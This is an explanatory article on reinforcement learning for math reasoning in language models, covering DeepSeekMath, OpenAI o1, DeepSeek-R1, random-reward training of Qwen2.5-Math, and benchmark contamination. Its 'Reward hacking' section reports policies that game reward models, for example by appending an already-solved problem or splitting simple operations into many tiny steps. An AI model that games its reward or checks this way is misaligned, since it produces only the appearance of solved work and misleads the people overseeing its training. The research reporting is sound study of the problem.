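DeepSeekMath began as a 7-billion-parameter model for writing code. The team trained it on another 500 billion tokens, more than half from a new collection of mathematical web pages, after removing passages that shared a run of ten words with MATH or other benchmarks. They then fine-tuned it on 776,000 problems with solutions. For RL, they used about 144,000 of those problems, all related to GSM8K and MATH, and sampled 64 solutions to each. They used Math-Shepherd's method to build the training data for their reward model.

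| Model | Prompt | Answers per problem | MATH score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-Base | Solved examples with written reasoning | 1 | 36.2% |
| DeepSeekMath-Instruct | Instruction to reason step by step and box the answer | 1 | 46.8% |
| DeepSeekMath-RL | Same instruction | 1 | 51.7% |
| DeepSeekMath-RL | Presumably the same instruction | 64, majority vote | 60.9% |

The instruction's wording comes from the model card, where DeepSeek tells users to use this instruction when testing both the Instruct and RL models.

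The base model already scored higher than the largest Minerva (33.6%), which has 77 times as many parameters. The next 10.6 points came with both fine-tuning and a new prompt, so fine-tuning may not account for the whole gain. The prompt probably mattered little, since the team reports similar results for DeepSeekMath with and without solved examples in the prompt. RL added 4.9 points with the same prompt, and voting added another 9.2.

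DeepSeekMath describes its 7-billion-parameter model's score of 51.7% as approaching the level of GPT-4, which it lists at 52.9%. Zhou and colleagues had listed GPT-4 at 42.2% the year before, and the smaller model would have beaten that figure by 9.5 points.

DeepSeekMath also compared training methods on a smaller, 1.3-billion-parameter version of the model. Fine-tuning on correct solutions worked clearly better when the solutions came from the current model instead of the original one, because the current model differs more from the original as training continues. GRPO did better still. Unlike this fine-tuning, GRPO makes bad solutions less likely and uses graded scores from a reward model, but the comparison can't show which of these differences helped. Rewarding each step gave better results than giving one reward for the whole solution.

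### More votes for the right answer, but no new solutions

DeepSeekMath then sampled many solutions from the Instruct and RL models at a temperature of 0.7. RL raised the accuracy of majority voting on both GSM8K and MATH, but it did not raise pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k solutions is correct.

Suppose the Instruct model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. With many samples, the vote goes to the wrong answer. If RL raises the right answer to 45% and lowers the wrong one to 30%, the vote goes to the right answer and the problem counts as solved. Pass@64 is practically 100% in both cases, because 64 failures in a row are almost impossible even at a 30% success rate. On a problem that the Instruct model never solves, RL has no correct solution to reinforce, so pass@64 stays at zero.

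The team concluded that the improvement seemed to come from "boosting the correct response from TopK rather than the enhancement of fundamental capabilities". In other words, RL made the model more likely to give right answers that were already among its likely ones. The score from a large vote also rose, so on some problems RL must have made the right answer the model's most common one. If RL had only made the model's most common answers more frequent, the single-answer score would have risen but the result of a large vote would not have changed.

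The finding comes from one model and one training run. The DeepSeekMath paper says pass@k may not have improved because the RL questions all came from the fine-tuning data and the solutions came from plain sampling, which seldom finds an approach the model doesn't already use. It proposes trying new questions and searching more widely for solutions. Researchers later disagreed about whether RL in general improves pass@k.

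### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when training produces outputs that score highly without doing what the designers wanted. Best-of-N can also pick a bad solution with a high score if the model happens to write one, but RL makes the model more likely to write such solutions each time one appears. The scores also contain errors. DeepSeekMath cites an estimate that about 20% of the annotations in PRM800K, OpenAI's set of human step labels, are wrong.

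*ScalePRM* (2025) reports a case in which the policy learned to exploit its reward models, which were language models that wrote out judgments of solutions. When the reward models checked solutions step by step, the training reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps. The policy had learned to attempt the given problem and then append a different, already solved problem. The reward model evaluated the whole text and gave it full marks, even though the answer to the given problem was wrong. With an outcome reward model, training went smoothly until about step 400 and then collapsed in the same way. The remedy was to add format rules that allowed only one boxed answer and no text after it.

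Rewards for individual steps can also encourage a model to write more steps. In another *ScalePRM* experiment, 40% of the reward was the average score of the steps, and the policy learned to split simple operations into many tiny steps that were easy to get right. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes models that repeat early steps to collect partial credit again. It subtracts 0.3 from the reward of a solution that repeats itself without reaching the answer.

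Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, traced much of the problem to how RL usually adds up step rewards. The standard method credits each step with its own reward and all the rewards after it. They trained a PRM on PRM800K and showed the effect of this method on a nine-step solution, in which the first three steps planned the work and the other six carried it out. The PRM scored the planning steps highly and several of the later steps low. Adding up the rewards gave the planning steps advantages of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, and all six later steps negative advantages. Training on such values taught the model to plan without solving anything. The team also saw models reduce their solutions to one step or none.

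Their alternative bases credit on the lowest-scoring step, as some researchers do when they use a PRM to choose answers. All nine advantages in the example become negative, with the largest penalties around the first low-scoring step. Training with summed rewards collapsed almost immediately, while the new method matched the results of training on checked final answers in about 30% of the steps. The best model based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B was also trained with automatic checks of the final answer on 10% of its problems.

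DeepSeekMath's step-reward version of GRPO also adds up later rewards, yet it worked better than outcome rewards. One difference is that it first subtracts the group's average step reward, so a step with an average reward adds nothing and unnecessary steps don't automatically raise the total. The KL penalty may also have helped. Reward hacking can't explain the rise in either team's MATH scores, because the benchmark's grader doesn't use the reward model's scores.

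Replacing the reward model with an automatic check of the answer removes these exploits. *Countdown-Code* (2026) argues that mathematics leaves no natural loophole under standard answer matching, but also says that nobody has studied natural reward hacking in mathematical training. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), however, conjectures that rewarding only final answers teaches models to guess an answer and test it, since this earns the same reward as a derivation. The trace errors that Uesato and colleagues found are consistent with this conjecture, but they are weak evidence of hacking because the model that imitated worked solutions made such errors too.

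Cheng and colleagues found that long, highly repetitive solutions sometimes passed the automatic answer check, and that training on them could make a model collapse within five updates.

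## OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek-R1: reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with a learned reward model raised DeepSeekMath's single-answer score on MATH by 4.9 points. Within a year, two companies had gained far more by running reinforcement learning on a large scale. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 with a score of 94.8% on MATH, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with 97.3% on MATH-500, both with one attempt per problem. o1 and R1 are reasoning models, meaning that reinforcement learning trained them to write long chains of thought before answering.

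*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek's method, and Guo, Yang and colleagues published a peer-reviewed account of the same work in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). For mathematics, the main change from DeepSeekMath was that a program set the reward by comparing each final answer with the reference answer, with no reward model judging the reasoning. This is called a verifiable reward.

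### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), large-scale RL taught o1 to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try a different approach when the current one isn't working. Accuracy on AIME rose smoothly with more RL and with more computation when answering. The charts of both trends use a logarithmic axis for compute, so each further gain takes a multiple of the compute already used.

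The announcement omits the algorithm, training data, source of rewards and token counts. OpenAI also withheld the chains of thought and showed users a summary written by the model, citing user experience, competitive advantage and its wish to monitor reasoning unaltered by training. It is reasonable to guess that o1 learned from automatically checked answers, but OpenAI did not confirm this.

| Model | MATH, one attempt | AIME 2024, one attempt | AIME 2024, vote over 64 | AIME 2024, best of 1,000 |
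|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 9.3% | 13.4% | not given |
| o1-preview | 85.5% | 44.6% | 56.7% | not given |
| o1 | 94.8% | 74.4% | 83.3% | 93% |

(OpenAI's text gives 12% for GPT-4o on AIME with one attempt, and its appendix gives 9.3%.)

OpenAI ran o1 at the highest setting for computation at answer time unless it stated otherwise. To get the 93% on AIME, it used best-of-N selection, in which a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 samples per problem. Selecting the final answer this way raised the score by almost 19 points. The learned scorer was therefore useful for selection, regardless of what OpenAI used for training.

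AIME has only 30 problems, so the voting scores correspond to 4, 17 and 25 correct answers. At 83%, the margin of error is about 13 points either way. The differences between the three models are much larger than that, but voting added only nine points for o1, or fewer than three problems.

The size of o1's lead on MATH depends on which GPT-4o score is used as the baseline. *DeepSeek-R1* lists the May 2024 version of GPT-4o at 74.6% on MATH-500, 14 points above OpenAI's figure for GPT-4o on MATH. Differences in the problems, prompt, grader or model version could each explain part of the gap. Measured against 74.6%, o1's lead falls from 34.5 points to about 20. Outsiders can no longer rerun o1-preview to check, because OpenAI has retired it from its API.

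### Rewards computed by rules

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. The team applied RL directly to this model, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions, and called the result R1-Zero. The reward for a mathematical answer had two parts with equal weight:

- The accuracy reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise.
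- The format reward is for putting the reasoning between a pair of tags, separate from the answer.

One problem in R1's training data defines S_n as the smallest possible value of the sum of √((2k − 1)² + a_k²) for k from 1 to n, where a₁ to aₙ are positive numbers that add up to 17. The task is to find the n for which S_n is an integer. The derivation leads to S_n = √(n⁴ + 289), which is an integer only for n = 12. The checking program compares only the boxed answer with the reference, so a faulty derivation that ended on 12 would earn the same accuracy reward as a correct one.

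DeepSeek used about 26,000 math questions for RL, each with a number, an expression or an equation as its answer. The team left out proofs because it is difficult to determine whether they are correct.

Guo and colleagues avoided learned reward models on reasoning tasks for two reasons. They had seen models exploit these reward models during large-scale RL, and retraining a reward model takes a lot of computation and complicates the process. The appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* repeats both points for process reward models (PRMs) and adds two more. A single step is hard to define in general reasoning, and it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. The team acknowledged that PRMs are good at reranking finished answers, but found their benefit in large-scale RL small for the computation they required.

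DeepSeek claims in the appendix that a PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", but its evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. It reports no figures from training on mathematics with a PRM. In its one documented case of reward hacking, the reward model scored helpfulness, and the reward kept rising while results on programming contests got worse. Cheng and colleagues trained successfully with a PRM once they combined the step rewards differently. DeepSeek's other objections, about the added computation and the difficulty of labelling steps, are better supported.

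### R1-Zero's progress on AIME

Training ran for 10,400 steps using GRPO, the algorithm from DeepSeekMath, with 16 sampled answers per question. It cost about $202,000, excluding the base model, at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour. During training, the model's single-attempt score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Majority voting raised the final score to 86.7%.

The answers also grew longer during training, although no rule rewarded length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. Guo and colleagues present this as the model developing its own ways of reasoning.

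A change in the token limit complicates that account, because some of the late gain came from the larger limit as well as from further training. The limit was 32,768 tokens per answer until step 8,200 and 65,536 afterward. The team reports that both accuracy and length jumped at this step as a result. The word "wait" was rare before step 4,000 and occasional until 7,000, and its use rose sharply after step 8,000, at about the time the limit doubled.

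The base model may also have seen long reasoning before RL. DeepSeek says its web data contained many answers written by OpenAI models, but that it did not add them on purpose. To test a model without this exposure, the team ran similar RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released a month before o1. The trained model reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. RL can thus produce large gains without examples from earlier reasoning models. Whether it adds ability or makes existing ability more reliable is a separate dispute.

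R1-Zero had less room to improve on MATH. Its accuracy on levels 1 to 3 soon reached 90% to 95% and stayed there. Its accuracy rose from about 78% to 95% on level 4 and from about 55% to 90% on level 5.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the original base model on a few thousand readable solutions, then applied RL. The team used the resulting model to help build a set of about 800,000 examples for another round of fine-tuning, and finished with more RL.

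| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, same base model, not a reasoning model | 90.2% | 39.2% |
| R1-Zero | 95.9% | 77.9% |
| R1 after the first fine-tuning | 94.2% | 59.0% |
| R1 after the first RL stage | 95.9% | 74.0% |
| R1 after the second fine-tuning | 95.4% | 78.1% |
| R1, final | 97.3% | 79.8% |
| o1, December 2024 version | 96.4% | 79.2% |

All of these scores are for single attempts, and those for o1 come from OpenAI. For its own models, DeepSeek averaged the scores of 16 answers per problem on MATH-500 and 64 on AIME, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer. It set the temperature to 0.6 because at temperature 0, long answers tended to be repetitive and scores varied more between versions of the model.

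MATH-500 was already a poor measure of progress for models this strong. The version of R1 after the first fine-tuning scored 19 points below R1-Zero on AIME but only 1.7 points below it on MATH-500. Similarly, the final R1 beat DeepSeek-V3 by 40.6 points on AIME but only 7.1 on MATH-500. The gaps between V3 and R1 may understate the effect of reasoning training, because DeepSeek had trained V3 partly on the outputs of an earlier version of R1.

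DeepSeek also fine-tuned smaller models on the 800,000 examples without any RL, a method known as distillation. One with 1.5 billion parameters, as many as the largest GPT-2, scored 83.9% on MATH-500. GPT-2 had scored 6.9% on the full test set.

Test problems in the training data could have inflated the MATH-500 scores. DeepSeek removed training texts that shared a run of ten words with a test question or solution, including about six million in mathematics alone. It acknowledged that this filter misses paraphrases and that benchmarks from before 2024 may be affected. AIME 2025 is a better check for memorization because it took place after R1's release. R1 scored 75% and o1 80%, so memorized problems can't explain most of their performance on AIME.

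### Fewer examples and more tokens

Few-shot examples had been a standard part of testing on MATH since 2021, but Guo and colleagues found that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" R1's performance. They gave no figures for this. They recommend describing the problem directly and specifying the answer format. Their prompt for MATH contains only the problem and a request to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box.

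They don't explain the effect. Short worked examples may lead the model to write short solutions, although RL trained it to write long ones. The RL training questions also came without examples, so a few-shot prompt differs from the prompts used in RL.

The token limit mattered more as prompts stopped including examples. GPT-3 could write up to 20 tokens per answer in 2021, Minerva up to 512 in 2022, and R1 up to 32,768. On 366 problems from competitions held in 2024, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning and solved 61.8%. It used fewer than 7,000 tokens on easy problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest.

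A score for one attempt therefore no longer implies a small amount of computation. The average R1 answer in this test was as long as 17 Minerva answers of the maximum length, but it still counts as one attempt under pass@1, whereas a vote over 17 short solutions is reported as maj@17.

The extra tokens seem to help more within one long answer than across many short ones. GPT-4o solved 24.7% of the same 366 problems with an average of 711 tokens. Voting over 16 of its answers takes more tokens than one R1 answer but barely improved the score. The team's explanation is that separate samples can't build on each other, whereas a long chain of thought can go back and correct an earlier step. Because the comparison involves two different models, it can't show how much of R1's lead comes from using one long answer. Voting still helped R1, raising its AIME score from 79.8% to 86.7%.

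Developers have since let users set the amount of reasoning. Some models take a thinking budget, which is a maximum number of reasoning tokens, and others take an effort level such as medium or high. Neither setting changes the model's weights. In Vals AI's tests on MATH-500, turning on extended thinking raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by almost 15 points. The research organisation Epoch AI found that extended thinking made the same model's output 10 to 20 times longer, depending on the budget.

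### How much pretraining the gains were worth

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that an ordinary model would have needed about ten times as much pretraining compute to match the early reasoning models, with a range from one to 100 times. The reasoning models had probably taken less than 20% more training compute than their ordinary counterparts.

To make the estimate, Epoch AI collected the training compute and benchmark scores of models from one family, such as OpenAI's GPT models, and fitted an S-shaped curve f that predicts a model's score from its compute. If an ordinary model used compute C₀ and its reasoning counterpart scores s, then

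Compute-equivalent gain = f⁻¹(s) / C₀

where f⁻¹(s) is the compute at which the curve reaches s. For o1 and GPT-4o, this gave a gain of about nine on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions. Epoch AI also used a mock version of AIME and the 1,324 level 5 problems in the MATH test set.

The result is sensitive to small differences in score. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that each tenfold increase in training compute adds about 12 points on GPQA Diamond. On that trend, a reasoning model that scores 12 points above its counterpart has a gain of 10, and a 24-point lead gives a gain of 100. An error of six points would change the estimate by a factor of about three. The estimate is even more sensitive near the top of the scale, where the curve flattens. On the usual S-shaped logistic curve, going from 90% to 95% takes almost four times as many tenfold increases in compute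 as going from 50% to 55%.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs the same weights with or without longer thinking, so researchers can separate the effect of training from the effect of thinking longer. Epoch AI compared each mode with the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that training and longer thinking contributed roughly equally. Since the gains multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain would mean a factor of about 3.2 from each.

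This split assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet differs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet only in its reasoning training. Anthropic has called it an upgraded version, which fits the assumption but doesn't confirm it. Even without extended thinking, the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens, so part of the gain credited to training may come from longer answers. The share due to thinking also depends on the thinking budget.

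Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain. It had few models to fit, some scores may reflect contamination, and OpenAI has not confirmed which ordinary model o1 came from. The method also leaves out other improvements in algorithms, which could make the estimate too low. The gain also differs between benchmarks. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its 64,000-token budget, it was four times as large on the mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning. The factor of ten is best read as a rough figure for tests with easily checked answers, such as MATH.

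### MATH and harder tests in late 2026

OpenAI had already written in the o1 announcement that MATH scores no longer distinguished the best models from one another. A single disputed answer could now change the ranking at the top of Artificial Analysis' MATH-500 leaderboard.

Leading models have since come close to the maximum score on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of far harder mathematics problems. Its top tier, Tier 4, is at research level. The writer Benjamin Todd reported in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) that models had reached 94% on FrontierMath by September, though he had predicted 32% by the end of the year. Errors in some of the problems make the last few points harder to interpret.

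*AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026) reported on 22 September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved the last FrontierMath Tier 4 problem that no model had solved. This means that each Tier 4 problem has been solved by at least one model, not that one model solves them all in a single attempt. Counting solved problems this way is closer to pass@k than to pass@1.

Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a successor that Epoch AI has already introduced. The successor consists of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still unsolved in August 2026. An AI system must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, so it gets no credit for guessing a final answer correctly. The system must also work within a fixed budget, whereas MATH doesn't limit how much an evaluator may spend.

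Spending more still helps at this level. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems and had experts grade the proofs. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for a total of $36. ProofCouncil, a harness (software that organizes a model's work on a task) built on the same model, solved nine for $1,888, about 52 times as much. With only ten problems, chance could explain a difference of two, but the gap was the same in the previous round, when a direct query solved five for $117 and the harness solved seven for $3,200. The direct query in October matched the harness's earlier result at about 1% of the cost, although this comparison is rough because the problems differed between rounds.

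## Qwen2.5-Math: large gains from random rewards

DeepSeek trained R1 on mathematics by rewarding correct answers. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, June 2025) reported that reinforcement learning with random rewards could raise the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model Alibaba had specialized for mathematics, by 21.4 points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. Researchers still disagree about why random rewards helped, but different prompts gave the same model most of the gain without any training.

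### The rewards and their results

The team trained the model with GRPO for 300 steps on DeepScaleR, a public set of competition problems. They sampled 16 solutions per problem and used no KL penalty. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 with one attempt per problem.

| Reward | Which solutions earn it | Gain | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Those that match the reference answer | +29.1 | 78.5% |
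| Majority vote | Those that match the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | +27.1 | 76.5% |
| One example | Correct solutions to a single training problem | +26.0 | 75.4% |
| Incorrect answers | Those that match a particular wrong answer | +24.1 | 73.5% |
| Random | Each solution, with a probability of 50% | +21.4 | 70.8% |
| Format | Those with something inside a `\boxed{}` command | +13.8 | 63.2% |

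For the incorrect rewards, the team kept only training problems on which the model's majority-vote answer was wrong, and rewarded solutions that gave the same wrong answer. These rewards still carry some information, because a wrong answer may be close to the right one and come from mostly sound reasoning, and because a solution must state a readable answer to earn the reward.

Random rewards carry no information about the solution. Most of the rewarded solutions are right, but this doesn't explain the gains, because GRPO compares each reward with the group average and so penalizes right solutions as often as it rewards them. Rewarding solutions with a probability of 70%, 30% or even 0.1% also raised scores, though at different speeds. At 0.1%, only about one in 63 groups of 16 solutions contains any reward. With a probability of zero, the model doesn't change.

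On AIME 2024, random and incorrect rewards each added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct ones. On AIME 2025, which took place after the model's release, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage, and every other reward changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

### Weak results on Llama and OLMo

Shao and colleagues repeated the training on eight other models. OLMo2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only with rewards based on correct answers. Meta's Llama3.1-8B-Instruct improved with rewards based on correct answers or majority votes. Random and incorrect rewards had little effect on the Llama and OLMo models or made them worse. Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B improved with every reward except the random one, which helped unreliably at best.

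The team also tested two published training methods that use little or no outside information about correct answers. One rewards agreement with the model's own majority vote on the test problems, and the other trains on a single example. Both worked on Qwen models but often failed on the other models tested. Many papers on reinforcement learning had tested their methods mainly or only on Qwen.

### A habit of reasoning in code

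Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it had no way to run the code, and it wrote the output itself. When asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a short program and then the output 10.816653826391969, which is correct to 14 decimal places. It then gave the correct answer, 3√13.

Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Random rewards gradually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. Rewards for correct answers also raised this share, but it later fell as the model got better at solving problems in words.

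To test whether writing code improved answers or only accompanied better ones, Shao and colleagues made every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python". This raised Qwen2.5-Math's score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 41.6% to 22.2%. OLMo2-7B and the Llama models wrote little or no code by default. A fine-tuned version of OLMo2-7B used code in 98% of its answers, but did worse with code than without.

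Code use doesn't explain all of the gains. When the team rewarded only solutions without Python, the format reward stopped helping, but incorrect rewards raised the MATH-500 score as much as before. Rewarding the model for not repeating itself also helped. Qwen2.5-Math models tend to get stuck repeating text, and answers with code often avoid this.

### How clipping could strengthen a habit

Random rewards don't depend on whether a solution uses code, so something else in the training must favour code. Shao and colleagues proposed that the cause was GRPO's clipping, which limits how far one batch of solutions can move a token's probability.

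With random rewards, upward and downward pushes on a token's probability cancel out on average as long as the probability stays within 20% of its value when the model wrote the solution. Once it has risen by more than 20%, the clip blocks upward pushes but still allows downward ones. Once it has fallen by more than 20%, the clip allows only upward pushes. The clip therefore tends to pull probabilities back towards their earlier values.

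The clip affects common and rare tokens differently. It can't pull down a token that starts at a probability of 85%, because the probability would first have to exceed 102%. It pulls down a token that starts at 2% as soon as the probability passes 2.4%. Training could therefore strengthen the model's existing tendencies, which helps only if they lead to correct answers.

In the team's experiments, the model's average token probability rose during training with clipping and stayed about the same without it. Random rewards gave no robust improvement once the team removed the effect of clipping. But two of their three ways of removing it also cut the number of weight updates to an eighth. The third only switched clipping off, and its results varied widely between runs, with some reaching high scores. Shao and colleagues' original abstract left the exact mechanism to future work, but the abstract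 of their February 2026 revision presents clipping as the explanation.

### Contamination of MATH-500

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued that random rewards helped the model retrieve memorized answers. Their evidence is that much of MATH-500 was apparently in the Qwen models' training data, which is called contamination. They gave each model the first part of a problem and checked whether it reproduced the rest word for word. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question, which asks how many values of n make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7.

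| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

(Share of problems whose remaining text the model reproduced exactly from the first 60%.)

The fall to zero on newer tests is strong evidence that the model memorized MATH-500 problems. If it were only good at guessing how competition problems end, it should also have guessed some of the new ones. Even when given only the first 40% of each problem's text, it reproduced the rest for 39.2% of MATH-500 problems.

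Wu and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of MATH-500 problems when given 60% of each problem's text, compared with 2.4% for Llama. This second comparison is less useful, because the Llama base model scored only 1.6% in the same setup when given the whole problem.

To test the rewards on problems the model couldn't have seen, the team generated arithmetic expressions from whole numbers, fractions, squares and cubes. They trained on 700 expressions with five steps of calculation, or 700 with ten, and held back 300 of each. Many answers are long decimals, such as 8586.00036544592, so an exact match is rare. They therefore gave partial credit for a close answer a when the reference was b:

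r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The two subtracted terms penalize the absolute and relative errors. With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave unstable results and no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

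Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards work on MATH-500 mainly because of contamination. Their arithmetic test supports this, but besides being new, it requires long exact calculations, while MATH requires finding an approach. A habit that helps with one may not help with the other. The small gains on AIME 2025 fit their explanation better, though that exam is small and much harder than MATH.

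Memorization and the code habit may overlap. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, so it wasn't only repeating stored answers. But it stopped using code when they put the problems in a different story. They suspect that its training data contained many solutions with code. The model could have memorized those methods along with the problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesizes that training on spurious rewards makes Qwen2.5 retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

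### The dispute over clipping

In December 2025, Chen, Li and colleagues argued in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that clipping is too rare to explain the gains. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards and nearly the same settings, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. They calculated that the ordinary part of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

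That calculation is inconclusive because it compares only the typical sizes of the two terms. With random rewards, the ordinary term averages to zero, but the correction need not. A small, consistent correction can add up over many updates even when the noise around it is much larger.

The training runs are better evidence. Over several independent runs, the model often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it, the reverse of what Shao and colleagues had found on average. To explain the difference, Chen and colleagues say that Shao's team left out the usual instruction to put the answer in a box. But the earlier paper lists that instruction in its default prompt, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear.

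They agree that clipping changes the model, but say it makes the output less varied. Without clipping, the output became more varied during training, and scores could rise either way. Clipping also kept training stable. Without it, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's solutions, improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards, then collapsed around step 150. With clipping, it made a comparable gain.

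Chen and colleagues propose that stronger models benefit more because random rewards do less damage when most solutions are already right. If n of the G solutions in a group are correct, random rewards lower their total advantage by an average of n(G − n)/G compared with accurate rewards. For a group of 16, this loss is 4 with eight correct solutions and 3 with twelve. But the loss equals the entire advantage that accurate rewards would give those solutions, before dividing by the standard deviation, so their average total advantage under random rewards is zero. The formula can help explain why training is steadier for strong models, but not why they improve.

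In response to concerns about contamination, they say that their training problems came from DeepScaleR, which doesn't overlap with the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math's training data. This doesn't address contamination of MATH-500, the test on which they measured the gains. They also point out that the distilled Llama model improved while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller and possibly contaminated model, did not improve as much. However, they report signs of MATH-500 contamination in both the distilled Llama's base model and its teacher, so its gain shows that the effect isn't limited to Qwen but can't rule out contamination.

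The distilled model's starting score is also suspiciously low. DeepSeek had reported 83.9% for a distilled model with less than a fifth as many parameters (1.5 billion), using a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer. Chen and colleagues used a limit of 8,192. Some of the gain may therefore have come from finishing more answers within the limit, though they don't report testing this.

### Nine starting scores for the same model

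The 21.4-point gain depends on the starting score of 49.4%, which is near the bottom of the range measured for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. The table lists scores for the same weights before any reinforcement learning.

| Measured by | Prompt and sampling | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Chat template, average of 16 samples | 48.8% |
| Shao and colleagues | Qwen's default prompt | 49.4% |
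| Wu and colleagues | Chat template, most probable tokens | 50.6% |
| Shao and colleagues | "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8% |
| Shao and colleagues | Detailed instructions for the last line | 61.6% |
| Shao and colleagues | Short request to reason and box the answer | 63.2% |
| Wu and colleagues | No template, average of 16 samples | 68.5% |
| Shao and colleagues | Meaningless Latin filler before the question | 68.8% |
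| Wu and colleagues | No template, most probable tokens | 72.2% |

A chat template surrounds the question with markers that separate the instructions, the user's message and the model's reply. It suits a model fine-tuned on conversations in that form, but Wu and colleagues note that the base model had no such training. Removing the template raised the base model's score by about 20 points but made almost no difference to the version Alibaba had fine-tuned to follow instructions.

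The filler text, the standard "Lorem ipsum", raised the score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, although Shao and colleagues say that random text doesn't always help.

The model trained on random rewards reached 70.8%, slightly below the highest baseline, the 72.2% that the untrained model scored without a template. The model trained on correct answers reached 78.5%, 6.3 points above that baseline. These comparisons are rough because the scores come from two papers and each has a margin of error of about four points. They still suggest that random rewards mostly undid the harm from the template, while correct rewards produced a further gain. Wu and colleagues likewise conclude that much of the apparent gain came from adapting to the template.

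Papers also report different starting scores for other Qwen models. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math at 44.4% before training, while Shao and colleagues list it at 36.2%.

### When training on format looks like better mathematics

Suppose a model can solve 70 of 100 problems, but with a certain template it fails to put its answer in a box on 20 of those. The grader can't find these answers, so the model scores 50%. If training then teaches it to box every answer, its score rises to 70%, although it can't solve any new problems. A better prompt would have given 70% at the start.

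Something like this probably happened with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With the default prompt, the grader could read only 78.9% of its answers. If the unreadable answers were right as often as the readable ones, fixing the format alone would have raised the score from 49.4% to about 62.6%. The run that rewarded only the format ended at 63.2%. The close match is partly luck, since that run had reached 71.4% at step 150 before falling.

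Even random rewards could teach the format by strengthening what Qwen2.5-Math usually does, since it already gave readable answers most of the time.

However, format can't explain all the differences. The detailed instructions produced the highest share of readable answers (93.1%), but the filler text scored 7.2 points higher even though only 84.1% of its answers were readable. The template also affects how the model reasons, including how often it uses code or gets stuck repeating itself.

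Improving the prompt before training reduces this problem. Shao and colleagues trained separate models with several of these prompts and found that three of them led to similar final scores despite different starting scores, so the final score is easier to interpret than the gain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained with reinforcement learning should at least outscore its base model when the base model is given ordinary few-shot or chain-of-thought prompts. Later audits applied stricter tests to many published gains at once.

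### Reinforcement learning on other models

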